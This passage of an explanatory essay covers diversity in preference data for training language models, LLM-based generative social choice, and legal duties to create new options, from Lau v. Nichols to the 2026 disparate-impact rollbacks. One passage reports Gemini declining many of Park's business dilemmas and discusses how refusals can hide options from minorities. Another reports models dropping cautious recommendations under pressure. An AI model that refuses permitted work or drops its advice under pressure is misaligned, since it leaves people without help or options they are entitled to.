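Zhang and colleagues therefore tried negatively correlated sampling, in which having one kind of answer in a set makes another of that kind less likely. They asked one model to write four responses at once that "represent diverse values". The shares rose to 60% for traditional answers and 53% for survival-oriented ones, although the request named neither value. So the models could write such answers but seldom did by default. Troshin and Fokkens (2025), in *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses*, also found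 that asking for several responses in one pass gives more variety than sampling them independently, with similar quality.

The next experiment tested whether this variety helps a model learn. The researchers took prompts from PRISM, an existing preference dataset, and prepared three versions of the candidate sets: independent answers from one model, the original independent answers from 21 models, and deliberately different answers from one model. GPT-4o played the part of a person with a single value, such as traditionalism, and always picked the answer that expressed it most. The researchers then applied four methods:

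1. Prompt steering shows the model ten preferred answers as examples.
2. Supervised fine-tuning trains it to imitate the preferred answers.
3. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones.
4. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has the model write new answers and rewards those that express the value better than an answer from the dataset.

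The table shows how often the adapted version of Llama 3.3 70B expressed the desired value better than the original did. A result of 50% means no improvement.

| Value and method | One model, independent answers | 21 models, independent answers | One model, deliberately different answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional, prompt steering | 50.5% | 51.6% | 58.5% |
| Traditional, fine-tuning | 50.2% | 54.1% | 70.8% |
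| Traditional, DPO | 49.8% | 52.9% | 81.6% |
| Traditional, GRPO | 61.6% | 58.9% | 79.4% |
| Survival, prompt steering | 43.3% | 52.3% | 53.0% |
| Survival, fine-tuning | 52.2% | 60.0% | 78.4% |
| Survival, DPO | 58.1% | 60.0% | 85.2% |
| Survival, GRPO | 57.3% | 62.2% | 88.4% |

Deliberately different answers also worked best for secular-rational and self-expression values. The only exception in the whole experiment was a smaller Llama model that the researchers prompted towards survival values. It reached 43% with the deliberately different answers and 49% with answers from 21 models.

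Using 21 models helped much less than asking one model for variety, because the models had similar tendencies. Similarly, *DivAlgo* (2026) found that combining several models' computer programs gave more variety than the most diverse single model, but that the models still all tended toward the approach most popular among human programmers.

### When training turns a majority into near unanimity

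A varied candidate set is not enough if the developer then combines everybody's choices to train one model. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) reviews earlier research and reports that studies have most consistently traced narrow outputs to post-training, the stage that includes preference training. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) traces the problem to a penalty that developers use to keep the model close to its earlier version. It argues that the usual form of this penalty makes the model give too much weight to majority opinions.

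Suppose the earlier version gives secular and religious answers equally often, and 70% of people prefer the secular one. In a standard model of such training, the odds of a secular answer afterwards are

(0.7 / 0.3)^(1/β),

where β is the strength of the penalty. With β = 1, the trained model gives secular answers 70% of the time, in line with people's preferences. With β = 0.5 the share is 84%, and with β = 0.1 it is over 99.9%. Zhang and colleagues used 0.05 in nearly all their DPO runs. The 30% who prefer the religious answer would then almost never see it, even if every candidate set had contained one.

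Zhang and colleagues avoided this in their experiment by training a separate model for each value. Slocum and colleagues split the penalty into two parts so that a developer can control variety separately, and their models expressed a wider range of viewpoints. Both approaches still need candidates that reveal what the minority prefers.

### How far the findings reach

In the training experiment, GPT-4o picked the preferred answers in place of people and also judged the results. On 120 comparisons that the researchers labelled by hand, it was 86% accurate for the first dimension and 78% for the second. Its errors affected all three versions of the data, so they are unlikely to explain such large differences between them. But real people rarely want the most traditional answer every time, so their choices would give a weaker signal.

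Survey participants also had to choose from a candidate set of answers written by Llama. In a smaller, earlier study, about 200 people in each country could describe the answer they wanted instead, which helped the researchers pick the two dimensions. But two broad dimensions still can't represent most of what people care about, such as a dialect or a disability.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) shows that conclusions that models are too alike depend on how much agreement one would expect from independent models, and on which models and questions one includes. The 41%, for example, could have been different with another set of prompts. The improvement from varied candidates depends less on such choices, because it was measured by comparing ways of training the same model on the same prompts.

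The 21 models date from 2025 or earlier, and nobody seems to have repeated the survey's value measurements on current ones. The closest test, *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (Tan, Nam and colleagues, 2026), had six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, write maths problems and comments on pupils' essays. It compared the results with 1,477 problems from a school curriculum and 3,021 comments by 61 teachers. With ordinary prompts, 81% of the models' maths problems called for a calculation, compared with 49% of those from the curriculum.

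Tan and colleagues then tried negatively correlated sampling and a related method that asks for 20 answers with their probabilities. The share of calculation problems fell to 64%, but much of the new variety was in wording and numbers. Problems that ask pupils to analyse someone's reasoning, or to connect two representations such as an equation and a graph, had each made up less than 1% of the models' output and stayed about as rare. A general measure of variety can improve while a kind of answer is still missing, so a developer who wants that kind should check for it directly.

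Zhang and colleagues used their method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. But recruits needed some English to take part, so the dataset may not represent people who speak none.

### Writing proposals that nobody had listed

In these experiments, a model writes options so that developers can learn from people's choices, but a model can also write options for a public decision. The 2016 Brexit referendum let British voters choose only between leaving the European Union and staying in it, so a compromise could not win, however many people would have liked it. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) drops the usual assumption that the alternatives are listed before the vote. People describe their views in their own words, and a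 model turns these into a short list of representative statements.

The process uses a language model for two tasks, which Fish and colleagues call queries:

- A discriminative query predicts how person i would rate statement α, written uᵢ(α).
- A generative query takes a group S and a number r, and writes the statement whose r-th highest rating within S is as high as possible. With r = 1 the statement only has to please one person, while with r equal to the size of S it has to be acceptable to everyone.

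Suppose n people are to get k statements. The process repeats three steps until it has written all k:

1. Use a generative query with r = n/k to write a statement for the people who remain.
2. Predict how each of them would rate it.
3. Add the statement to the list, assign it to the n/k people who would rate it highest, and remove them.

If both queries work perfectly, the list satisfies a standard called balanced justified representation. Each statement represents an equal share of the people, and there is no possible statement that a group of n/k or more people would all rate at θ or higher while each of them rates their assigned statement below θ. Proportional clustering gives a similar guarantee over known options, but this one covers every statement anybody could write.

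To see why it holds, suppose a group has such an objection, and consider the round in which the process first removes one of its members. The whole group was still present when that round began, so n/k people would have rated at least one possible statement θ or higher. The generative query must therefore have found a statement at least that good. The process assigned it to the n/k people who liked it most, so all of them, including the removed group member, rate it θ or higher. This contradicts the assumption that every member of the group rates their own statement below θ.

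Suppose the city asks its 100 unemployed residents what training they need and wants five proposals, each representing 20 people. The 80 residents without small children would rate a full-time course at 6 out of 6, and the 20 parents would rate a part-time course with childcare at 6. The first four proposals might all be for full-time courses, leaving only the parents to be represented. If the parents have written about school hours and childcare, the model can propose the part-time course even though no official had thought of it.

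With 19 parents and 81 others, the guarantee no longer protects the parents. In the last round, one person who wants a full-time course is left with them, and the query has to find a statement acceptable to all 20. If all 20 would rate a compromise 3, while the parents would rate the part-time course 6 and the other person would rate it 1, the model proposes the compromise.

A model also has to process what everyone has written, which may be too much text if the population is large. Fish and colleagues prove that the guarantee can fail if each generative query covers slightly fewer than n/k people. But their proof uses artificial preferences, in which almost any small group has a statement that appeals to it alone. If opinions have a simpler structure, random samples are enough, and their size doesn't depend on the size of the population.

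### Tests on opinions about abortion

In August 2024, Fish and colleagues asked 100 US residents about abortion policy and used GPT-4o for both queries. Each participant also rated five example statements from 0 to 6. The model's predictions of withheld ratings were off by 0.93 points on average, and they put pairs of different ratings in the right order 87% of the time.

Writing statements was harder, because GPT-4o was poor at finding people who might agree with one another. The researchers used a clustering algorithm for that and had the model write a statement for each cluster. To test the model's writing, they drew 1,000 random groups of four participants and compared one generated statement with the four that the participants had written. They scored each statement by its lowest predicted rating within the group. The generated statement beat all four others 61% of the time, whereas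 a statement only as good as theirs would do so 20% of the time.

The final list had three statements in favour of abortion rights, one against, and one expressing unease about abortion but support for keeping it legal in cases of special hardship. A new sample of 100 people rated the statements, and the researchers matched 20 people to each statement to maximise the average rating. Of the 100, 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one gave a rating below "well". When the researchers simply asked GPT-4o for five representative statements, these numbers were 78 and three, so the more elaborate process improved the list only modestly.

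The list did leave out one small minority. Five people gave the top rating to a statement from the simpler list that would make abortion a crime in all cases, but gave a lower rating to the statement assigned to them. This doesn't violate the standard, because a violation would require 20 such people.

### Word limits and imperfect predictions

The original guarantee assumes that the language model answers queries perfectly, and it fixes the number of statements but not their length. *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) relaxes both assumptions. It limits the total number of words and gives each person an equal share. With 80 people and 160 words, each person controls two words, so 20 people can together claim a 40-word statement.

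Boehmer and colleagues also calculate how errors weaken the guarantee. Suppose predicted ratings can be wrong by up to β points, supporters of a generated statement may like it δ points less than intended, and the statement attracts only a fraction γ of the supporters that the best one would have. A group may then have to be 1/γ times as large for the guarantee to protect it, and its members' ratings may fall short by up to 2β + δ points. With β = 1, δ = 0 and γ = 0.8, a 40-word statement requires 25 people instead of 20, and the shortfall can reach two points. The calculation also accounts for a model's tendency to write less than the limit allows. They prove that no process can guarantee a smaller shortfall in ratings, and that the required group size is close to the smallest possible.

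They tested the process on three sets of 80 drug reviews and on comments from 41 people in an online consultation in Bowling Green, Kentucky. Average satisfaction was between 3.4 and 3.9 on a scale from 1 to 6, compared with 2.5 to 3.3 for four simpler methods. The difference was statistically significant in 14 of the 16 comparisons. To test proportionality, they sampled 100 alternative statements for each dataset and checked whether each one would give a large enough group grounds to object. Between 5% and 19% of the alternatives did so under the new process, compared with 13% to 68% under the simpler methods.

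However, GPT-4o also supplied the satisfaction ratings, though with a different prompt. The same error about a group's views could therefore affect both the list and its evaluation. The abortion study is stronger evidence in this respect because real people rated the statements.

### The model's own bias

A city that asks a model for proposals relies on the model instead of its officials' imagination. Boehmer and colleagues warn that a model could distort the list by mispredicting some people's ratings or by writing too few statements for some viewpoints. The guarantee doesn't remove this danger, because β is the largest error for any person. Suppose the model's predictions are off by 0.8 points for 90 people and by 2.1 points for the other ten. The average error is only 0.93 points, but the guarantee allows a shortfall of 4.2 points on a seven-point scale.

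As a safeguard for important decisions, Fish and colleagues propose that participants vote on statements written by other participants as well as on the model's list. The organisers would adopt the list only if none of these statements gave a large enough group a reason to object. This would catch a model that left out the parents' request for childcare, if at least one parent had proposed it in a statement. It can't reveal a good option that neither the model nor any participant has written.

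Training may also limit which options a model will support. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) is named after the range of recommendations that a model can produce after its developer has trained it to follow certain values. In one of the paper's 20 business dilemmas, contamination in a food factory is below the legal limit but rising, and the company can halt production or continue and monitor. Park asked each model 50 times under neutral conditions, then added pressure from shareholders, a financial crisis or competitors. Park counted a recommendation as reversed if a model that had favoured the cautious option now chose the other one in most of its answers.

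| Model | Cases in which the model first favoured caution | Reversed under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B before preference and safety training | 30 | 66.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B after it | 57 | 8.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 60 | 25.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 60 | 1.7% |

The two Llama versions differ only in their later training, so this comparison is good evidence that this training makes recommendations harder to change. Part of the gap arises because the version without it was close to evenly split to begin with. It chose the cautious option 58% of the time on average in the relevant cases, so a little pressure could change its recommendation.

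In a second experiment, the same two versions ranked five groups by priority in decisions such as cutting costs. Before the training, shareholders came first in 69% of rankings and customers in 8%. Afterwards, shareholders came first in 28% and customers in 42%. The rankings were about as uneven as before, so training had replaced one set of priorities with another.

This only partly supports the objection. Park's models chose between two given options or ranked a given list, whereas generative social choice requires a model to write new options. A model might describe an option well even if it would never recommend it. Park also deliberately used simple prompts, so the results don't show that better prompts would fail, although Park concludes that they would. In the survey experiment, simply asking for diverse values raised the share of sets with a traditional answer from 15% to 60%. A generative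 query goes further by giving the model the group's own words.

Refusals limit the options more clearly. Park left Google's Gemini out of the main analysis because it declined to answer many of the dilemmas, and a model that won't discuss an option can't list it. Some refusals are useful, since few people would want a model that readily recommends selling contaminated food. But the developer decides what the model refuses, and a minority that needs an excluded option may never learn that the model left it out.

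Boehmer and colleagues hope to eventually use their process for participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on city projects. The model would have to propose projects that residents want and the city can afford, and somebody would have to estimate each project's cost. They considered this beyond GPT-4o but thought later models might manage it. Even then, the part-time course would be in the city's outcome space only once the city agreed to run it.

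## When the law requires a new option

Some laws require decision-makers to create an option they have never offered, so a city might have to run a part-time course. Most discrimination law requires less. The table applies three legal duties to the city's training programme. A parent would gain $2,000 a year from the long full-time course, $3,000 from the shorter one and $9,000 from a part-time one, which the city does not offer.

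| Duty | What the city must do | Most a parent can gain |
|---|---|---|
| Distribute existing options without discrimination | Admit parents to both full-time courses on the same terms as everyone else | $3,000 |
| Adopt a less discriminatory way of reaching the same goal | Replace a practice that puts parents at a disadvantage if another would work as well | $3,000, or $9,000 if a part-time course counts as such a replacement |
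| Create a missing option | Open a part-time course | $9,000 |

### Identical lessons in San Francisco

In the early 1970s, San Francisco's public schools had 2,856 pupils of Chinese ancestry who didn't speak English. About 1,000 of them got extra English lessons. The other 1,800 or so had the same teachers and textbooks as everybody else and couldn't understand them. A policy that gives everyone the same lessons satisfies individual fairness, statistical parity and envy-freeness. A federal appeals court also found it lawful, reasoning that pupils start school with different advantages that the schools had not created.

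In *Lau v. Nichols* (1974), all nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court voted to reverse the lower court's decision. The majority held that "the same facilities, textbooks, teachers, and curriculum" do not amount to equal treatment for pupils who can't understand the lessons. California made children attend school and refused a diploma to anyone who was not proficient in English, so schools were requiring pupils to already have a skill that the schools were supposed to teach.

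The ruling rested on Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin in federally funded programmes. Regulations under Title VI also banned methods that had the effect of defeating a programme's aims for one of these groups. Under that test, a court considers what pupils gain from their schooling, so it can detect a bad outcome space that a comparison of treatment would miss. Federal guidelines from 1970 went further, requiring school districts to take "affirmative steps" to open their teaching to these pupils. Three justices relied on the guidelines because the schools had only failed to act, which the statute alone might not have forbidden.

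The Court named English lessons and teaching in Chinese as two possible new options, said there might be others, and sent the case back to the lower courts without choosing one itself.

### What later rulings left of *Lau*

Because *Lau* relied on a statute rather than the Constitution, it was harder to enforce than the school desegregation ruling in *Brown v. Board of Education*, as Education Week (2024) explains. The Supreme Court could also narrow it by reinterpreting the statute, and did so in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), a case about Alabama's English-only driving licence tests. The majority wrote that Title VI itself forbids only intentional discrimination and that the Court had "since rejected" the broader reading in *Lau*. Private individuals therefore could not sue to enforce the Title VI regulations against discriminatory effects. The Court assumed the regulations were valid,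 which left federal agencies to enforce them.

The Education Department gave up much of that role on July 23, 2026, when it removed disparate-impact provisions from its Title VI regulations, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). A practice has a disparate impact when it puts one group at a disadvantage, whatever the intention behind it. The change took effect immediately, without the usual period for public comment.

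Pupils like those in *Lau* still have some protection, because Congress passed a separate law seven months after the ruling. Under that law, an educational agency denies equal opportunity if it fails to take "appropriate action to overcome language barriers" that keep its students from participating equally. Pupils can sue without proving that anyone meant to discriminate. But the law covers only language barriers in education, so it would not have helped the drivers in Alabama.

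### Accommodating one person at a time

US disability law imposes a broader duty to create options. Under the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990, an employer discriminates if it refuses a reasonable accommodation to a qualified worker or applicant with a disability, unless the accommodation would cause undue hardship. The act's examples include part-time schedules, modified examinations and interpreters, which an employer may have to provide even if it has never offered them to anyone before.

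One person is enough to trigger this duty. In *Lau*, by contrast, Justice Harry Blackmun wrote that "numbers are at the heart of this case" and that he would not consider the ruling decisive for a single child who spoke only German or Polish.

Undue hardship means significant difficulty or expense, judged partly by the employer's resources. A $20,000 adjustment might be an undue hardship for a shop with 20 employees but not for a national bank. The employer also doesn't have to remove a job's essential tasks or create a new position. In *US Airways v. Barnett* (2002), a cargo handler with an injured back wanted to keep a mailroom job that colleagues with more seniority could claim. The Supreme Court ruled that an accommodation is ordinarily unreasonable if it breaks a seniority system. But it rejected the airline's argument that the act never requires an employer to prefer a disabled worker,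 reasoning that any accommodation treats that worker differently.

Suppose an employer uses software to score recorded video interviews, and an applicant's stammer lowers her score. The software can only advance or reject her. A fairness rule could change the score she needs, but she may want a written test instead, which the disability act can require the employer to offer. California's civil rights regulations on automated decisions, in force since October 2025, say that employers may need to provide accommodations when an automated system measures abilities like reaction time.

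The duty is strong but covers few people. A resident who can only study part-time because of a chronic illness could ask the city for a part-time schedule under the act's rules for public services. The city could refuse if this would fundamentally alter the programme. A parent who needs the same schedule because of childcare has no claim under the act.

### A Greek accountant's missing exception

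Iakovos Thlimmenos, a Jehovah's Witness, spent two years in a Greek prison in the 1980s for refusing to wear a military uniform. In 1988 he came second among 60 candidates in an examination for 12 posts as a chartered accountant. The profession's board turned him down because the law excluded anyone convicted of a serious crime. The Greek government defended the law as neutral, since it applied to every such conviction.

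In *Case of Thlimmenos v. Greece* (2000), the European Court of Human Rights unanimously found discrimination. It held that a state can discriminate by failing, without an objective and reasonable justification, to "treat differently persons whose situations are significantly different". Greece had no such justification for excluding Thlimmenos from accountancy. It could exclude some offenders, but refusing to wear a uniform for religious reasons does not suggest dishonesty, and he had already served his sentence.

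Refusal was the board's only lawful outcome for someone with his conviction. The government raised this in its defence, but the European Court of Human Rights ruled that the state had violated his rights by passing a law without suitable exceptions. The court placed the responsibility on the people who decided which outcomes the board could choose. The same reasoning could apply to a public body that gives its staff or its software a fixed list of outcomes.

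However, the post that Thlimmenos wanted already existed, and an exception would have let him take it. The missing option was civilian service for people who refuse to join the army, which Greece introduced in 1997. The court did not decide whether the lack of civilian service had violated his freedom of religion, but it decided a similar question in *Bayatyan v. Armenia* (2011). It ruled that Armenia had violated a Jehovah's Witness's freedom of religion by imprisoning him when it offered no civilian service.

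### Searching for a less discriminatory algorithm

The duty to look for a better way of reaching the same goal comes from US law on disparate impact. JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026) traces it to the 1971 case *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, in which the Supreme Court held that employment practices that disproportionately exclude minority candidates can be illegal whatever the employer's intent. Similar claims exist in lending and housing. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, describe how a case proceeds:

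1. The plaintiff shows that a practice has a disparate impact, for instance that a bank approves fewer women than men.
2. The bank can respond that the practice serves a legitimate business goal, such as predicting who will repay.
3. The plaintiff can still win by presenting an alternative that serves the goal equally well and has less disparate impact.

Such an alternative often exists because many models can be equally accurate. Suppose a bank receives 100 applications from men and 100 from women, and two models each predict repayment correctly for 170 of the 200 people. The first approves 60 men and 40 women, and the second approves 58 men and 50 women. The second is less discriminatory because it reduces the gap in approval rates from 20 percentage points to eight without losing accuracy.

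Courts cannot identify a genuine alternative from measured results alone. Laufer and colleagues prove this with a rule that approves exactly the people who repaid in the bank's old data and everyone who applied later. The rule is perfectly accurate on the old data and has no disparity on the new, but no bank could use it. They conclude that a court has to judge whether a proposed model can reasonably be expected to work for future applicants. They also prove that finding a model with a smaller disparity at a given level of usefulness is computationally intractable in general. In practice, randomly generating similar models sometimes reduced the disparity without making the model less useful.

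Their search covers only other models and keeps the training data and prediction target fixed. They note that a plaintiff in a real lawsuit could challenge those too. Better data or a better target might change who gets a loan, but the loan itself would stay the same.

In *Fairness vs Performance*, Wilms and Heitz (2026) consider every possible rule for making a yes-or-no decision and determine which ones give the best combinations of fairness and benefit to the decision-maker. The best rules apply a separate cut-off to each group, and some select people with a lower chance of success over people with a higher one.

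They also let a person's benefit depend on both the decision and the later result, so they can account for a loan that harms borrowers who default. But the analysis takes these benefits as given, so the search would not find a loan with lighter penalties.

Under the law, an alternative can be something other than a different model. In 2012 the US Justice Department brought a disparate-impact case against Luther Burbank Savings, a California bank that had set a $400,000 minimum for many of its home loans. The department argued that the minimum disproportionately excluded Black and Hispanic borrowers, and the bank settled. Removing such a minimum adds smaller loans to the outcome space. So a disparate-impact claim can produce a new option if the option is a modest variation on what the defendant already sells.

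The city's parents would find it harder to win. If the city admits everyone to course A, the admission rate is 100% for both parents and non-parents, so the claim fails at the first step unless the court compares what people gain. Being a parent is also not usually a protected characteristic, so the parents might have to argue that the programme disadvantages women. The part-time course must also serve the city's goal as well as the present courses do. It would if the goal is to raise earnings, but the city could say that its goal is to train people cheaply, and the new course costs $60,000 more.

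### The rules in late 2026

The US government has largely stopped enforcing the rules on disparate impact. In April 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies not to rely on disparate impact when enforcing anti-discrimination law. ABC News reports that later that year the Justice Department, the Department of Energy and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces employment discrimination law, rescinded their guidance on it.

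More agencies followed in 2026. The Transportation Department rescinded its disparate-impact rule in June (Claims Journal, *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission gave up such cases in August (Law360, *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*). The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau eliminated or narrowed three protections in its fair-lending regulation, and civil rights and community groups sued over this change on October 29 (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026).

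On June 9, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the EEOC's interpretation of disparate-impact law, including its hiring guidelines, is unconstitutional. According to Knappenberger (2026), in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, the opinion narrows the law so that an employer would only have to show that a practice is rational or helpful for a valid business purpose. The plaintiff would have to prove that the practice, not an outside factor, caused the disparity, and that an equally effective alternative exists. The EEOC has since submitted a proposal for White House review that would withdraw the guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

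None of this repeals the statutes. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that private lawsuits and state-law claims remain possible. Some states have extended their laws to AI. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in hiring, promotion and similar decisions if the effect is to discriminate against a protected group, and has required them to tell workers when they use it. California's regulations likewise apply existing employment discrimination law to automated systems. Apart from the duty to accommodate, these rules mainly concern allocation, meaning who gets the job or the promotion, so an employer can comply without considering whether the jobs suit everyone.

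The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates "high-risk" systems, including those used for hiring, credit scoring and admission to training. Developers must examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and take steps to correct them. Before using such a system, public bodies and some companies must also identify which groups it is likely to affect and how it could harm them. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, in most cases until December 2027 at the latest.

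A European city that used software to assign residents to courses would therefore have to consider how the software might harm parents, but the act would not require it to check whether any of the courses suited them. The duty to add an option comes from older law, such as a 2000 directive that requires employers to accommodate disabled workers unless the burden is disproportionate.

### The case against a broad duty

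Legislators could extend the duty of accommodation to every group that existing options serve badly, but this could be very expensive. New options have fixed costs, so the cost per person is highest for the smallest groups. The part-time course costs an extra $60,000 a year and raises each parent's earnings by $6,000 compared with course B, so it pays for itself with ten parents but not with five. A hardship test based only on the city's budget could require a rich city to open the course for one parent and excuse a poor city from opening it for 20. Some courts avoid this by also comparing costs with benefits. In *Vande Zande v. Wisconsin* (1995), a disability case, a federal appeals court held that an accommodation is not reasonable if its cost is clearly disproportionate to its benefit.

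Such a duty would also be vague. A bank can calculate whether its approval rates match, but it can't check whether it has thought of every useful loan. Even the narrow duty in *Lau* caused long disputes. *Bilingual Education in the 1980’s* (White, 1984) found that, ten years after the ruling, experts still disagreed about what bilingual education was, whether it worked and which children needed it. The search for less discriminatory algorithms is less vague, though it also depends on a judgement of what is reasonable. In those cases a court has a specific model to consider, and the law could require a plaintiff who claims that an option is missing to propose something equally specific.

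It is also unclear who should decide which needs count. If legislators list the protected groups, they may leave out people like the city's parents. If judges decide case by case, they have to design courses and loans, which they have little training to do. Agencies have more expertise, but their priorities can change with the government. For example, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has withdrawn its 2020 advice on how lenders could design credit programmes for underserved communities, according to Law360's *CFPB Scraps 'Outdated' Credit Access Program Guidelines*.

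The Justice Department argues that the EEOC's guidelines pressured employers to discriminate by race, and it would probably object even more to an option reserved for one racial group, such as a loan that only Black customers could get. But an option defined by a need, such as evening classes or smaller loans, can be open to everyone and still mainly benefit a minority.

A more modest duty would be to listen to requests and give reasons for refusing them. US disability regulations already encourage employers to discuss possible accommodations with the person who needs one. Under such a duty, the city's officials could still turn down the part-time course, but they would have to explain to the parents why $60,000 was too much.
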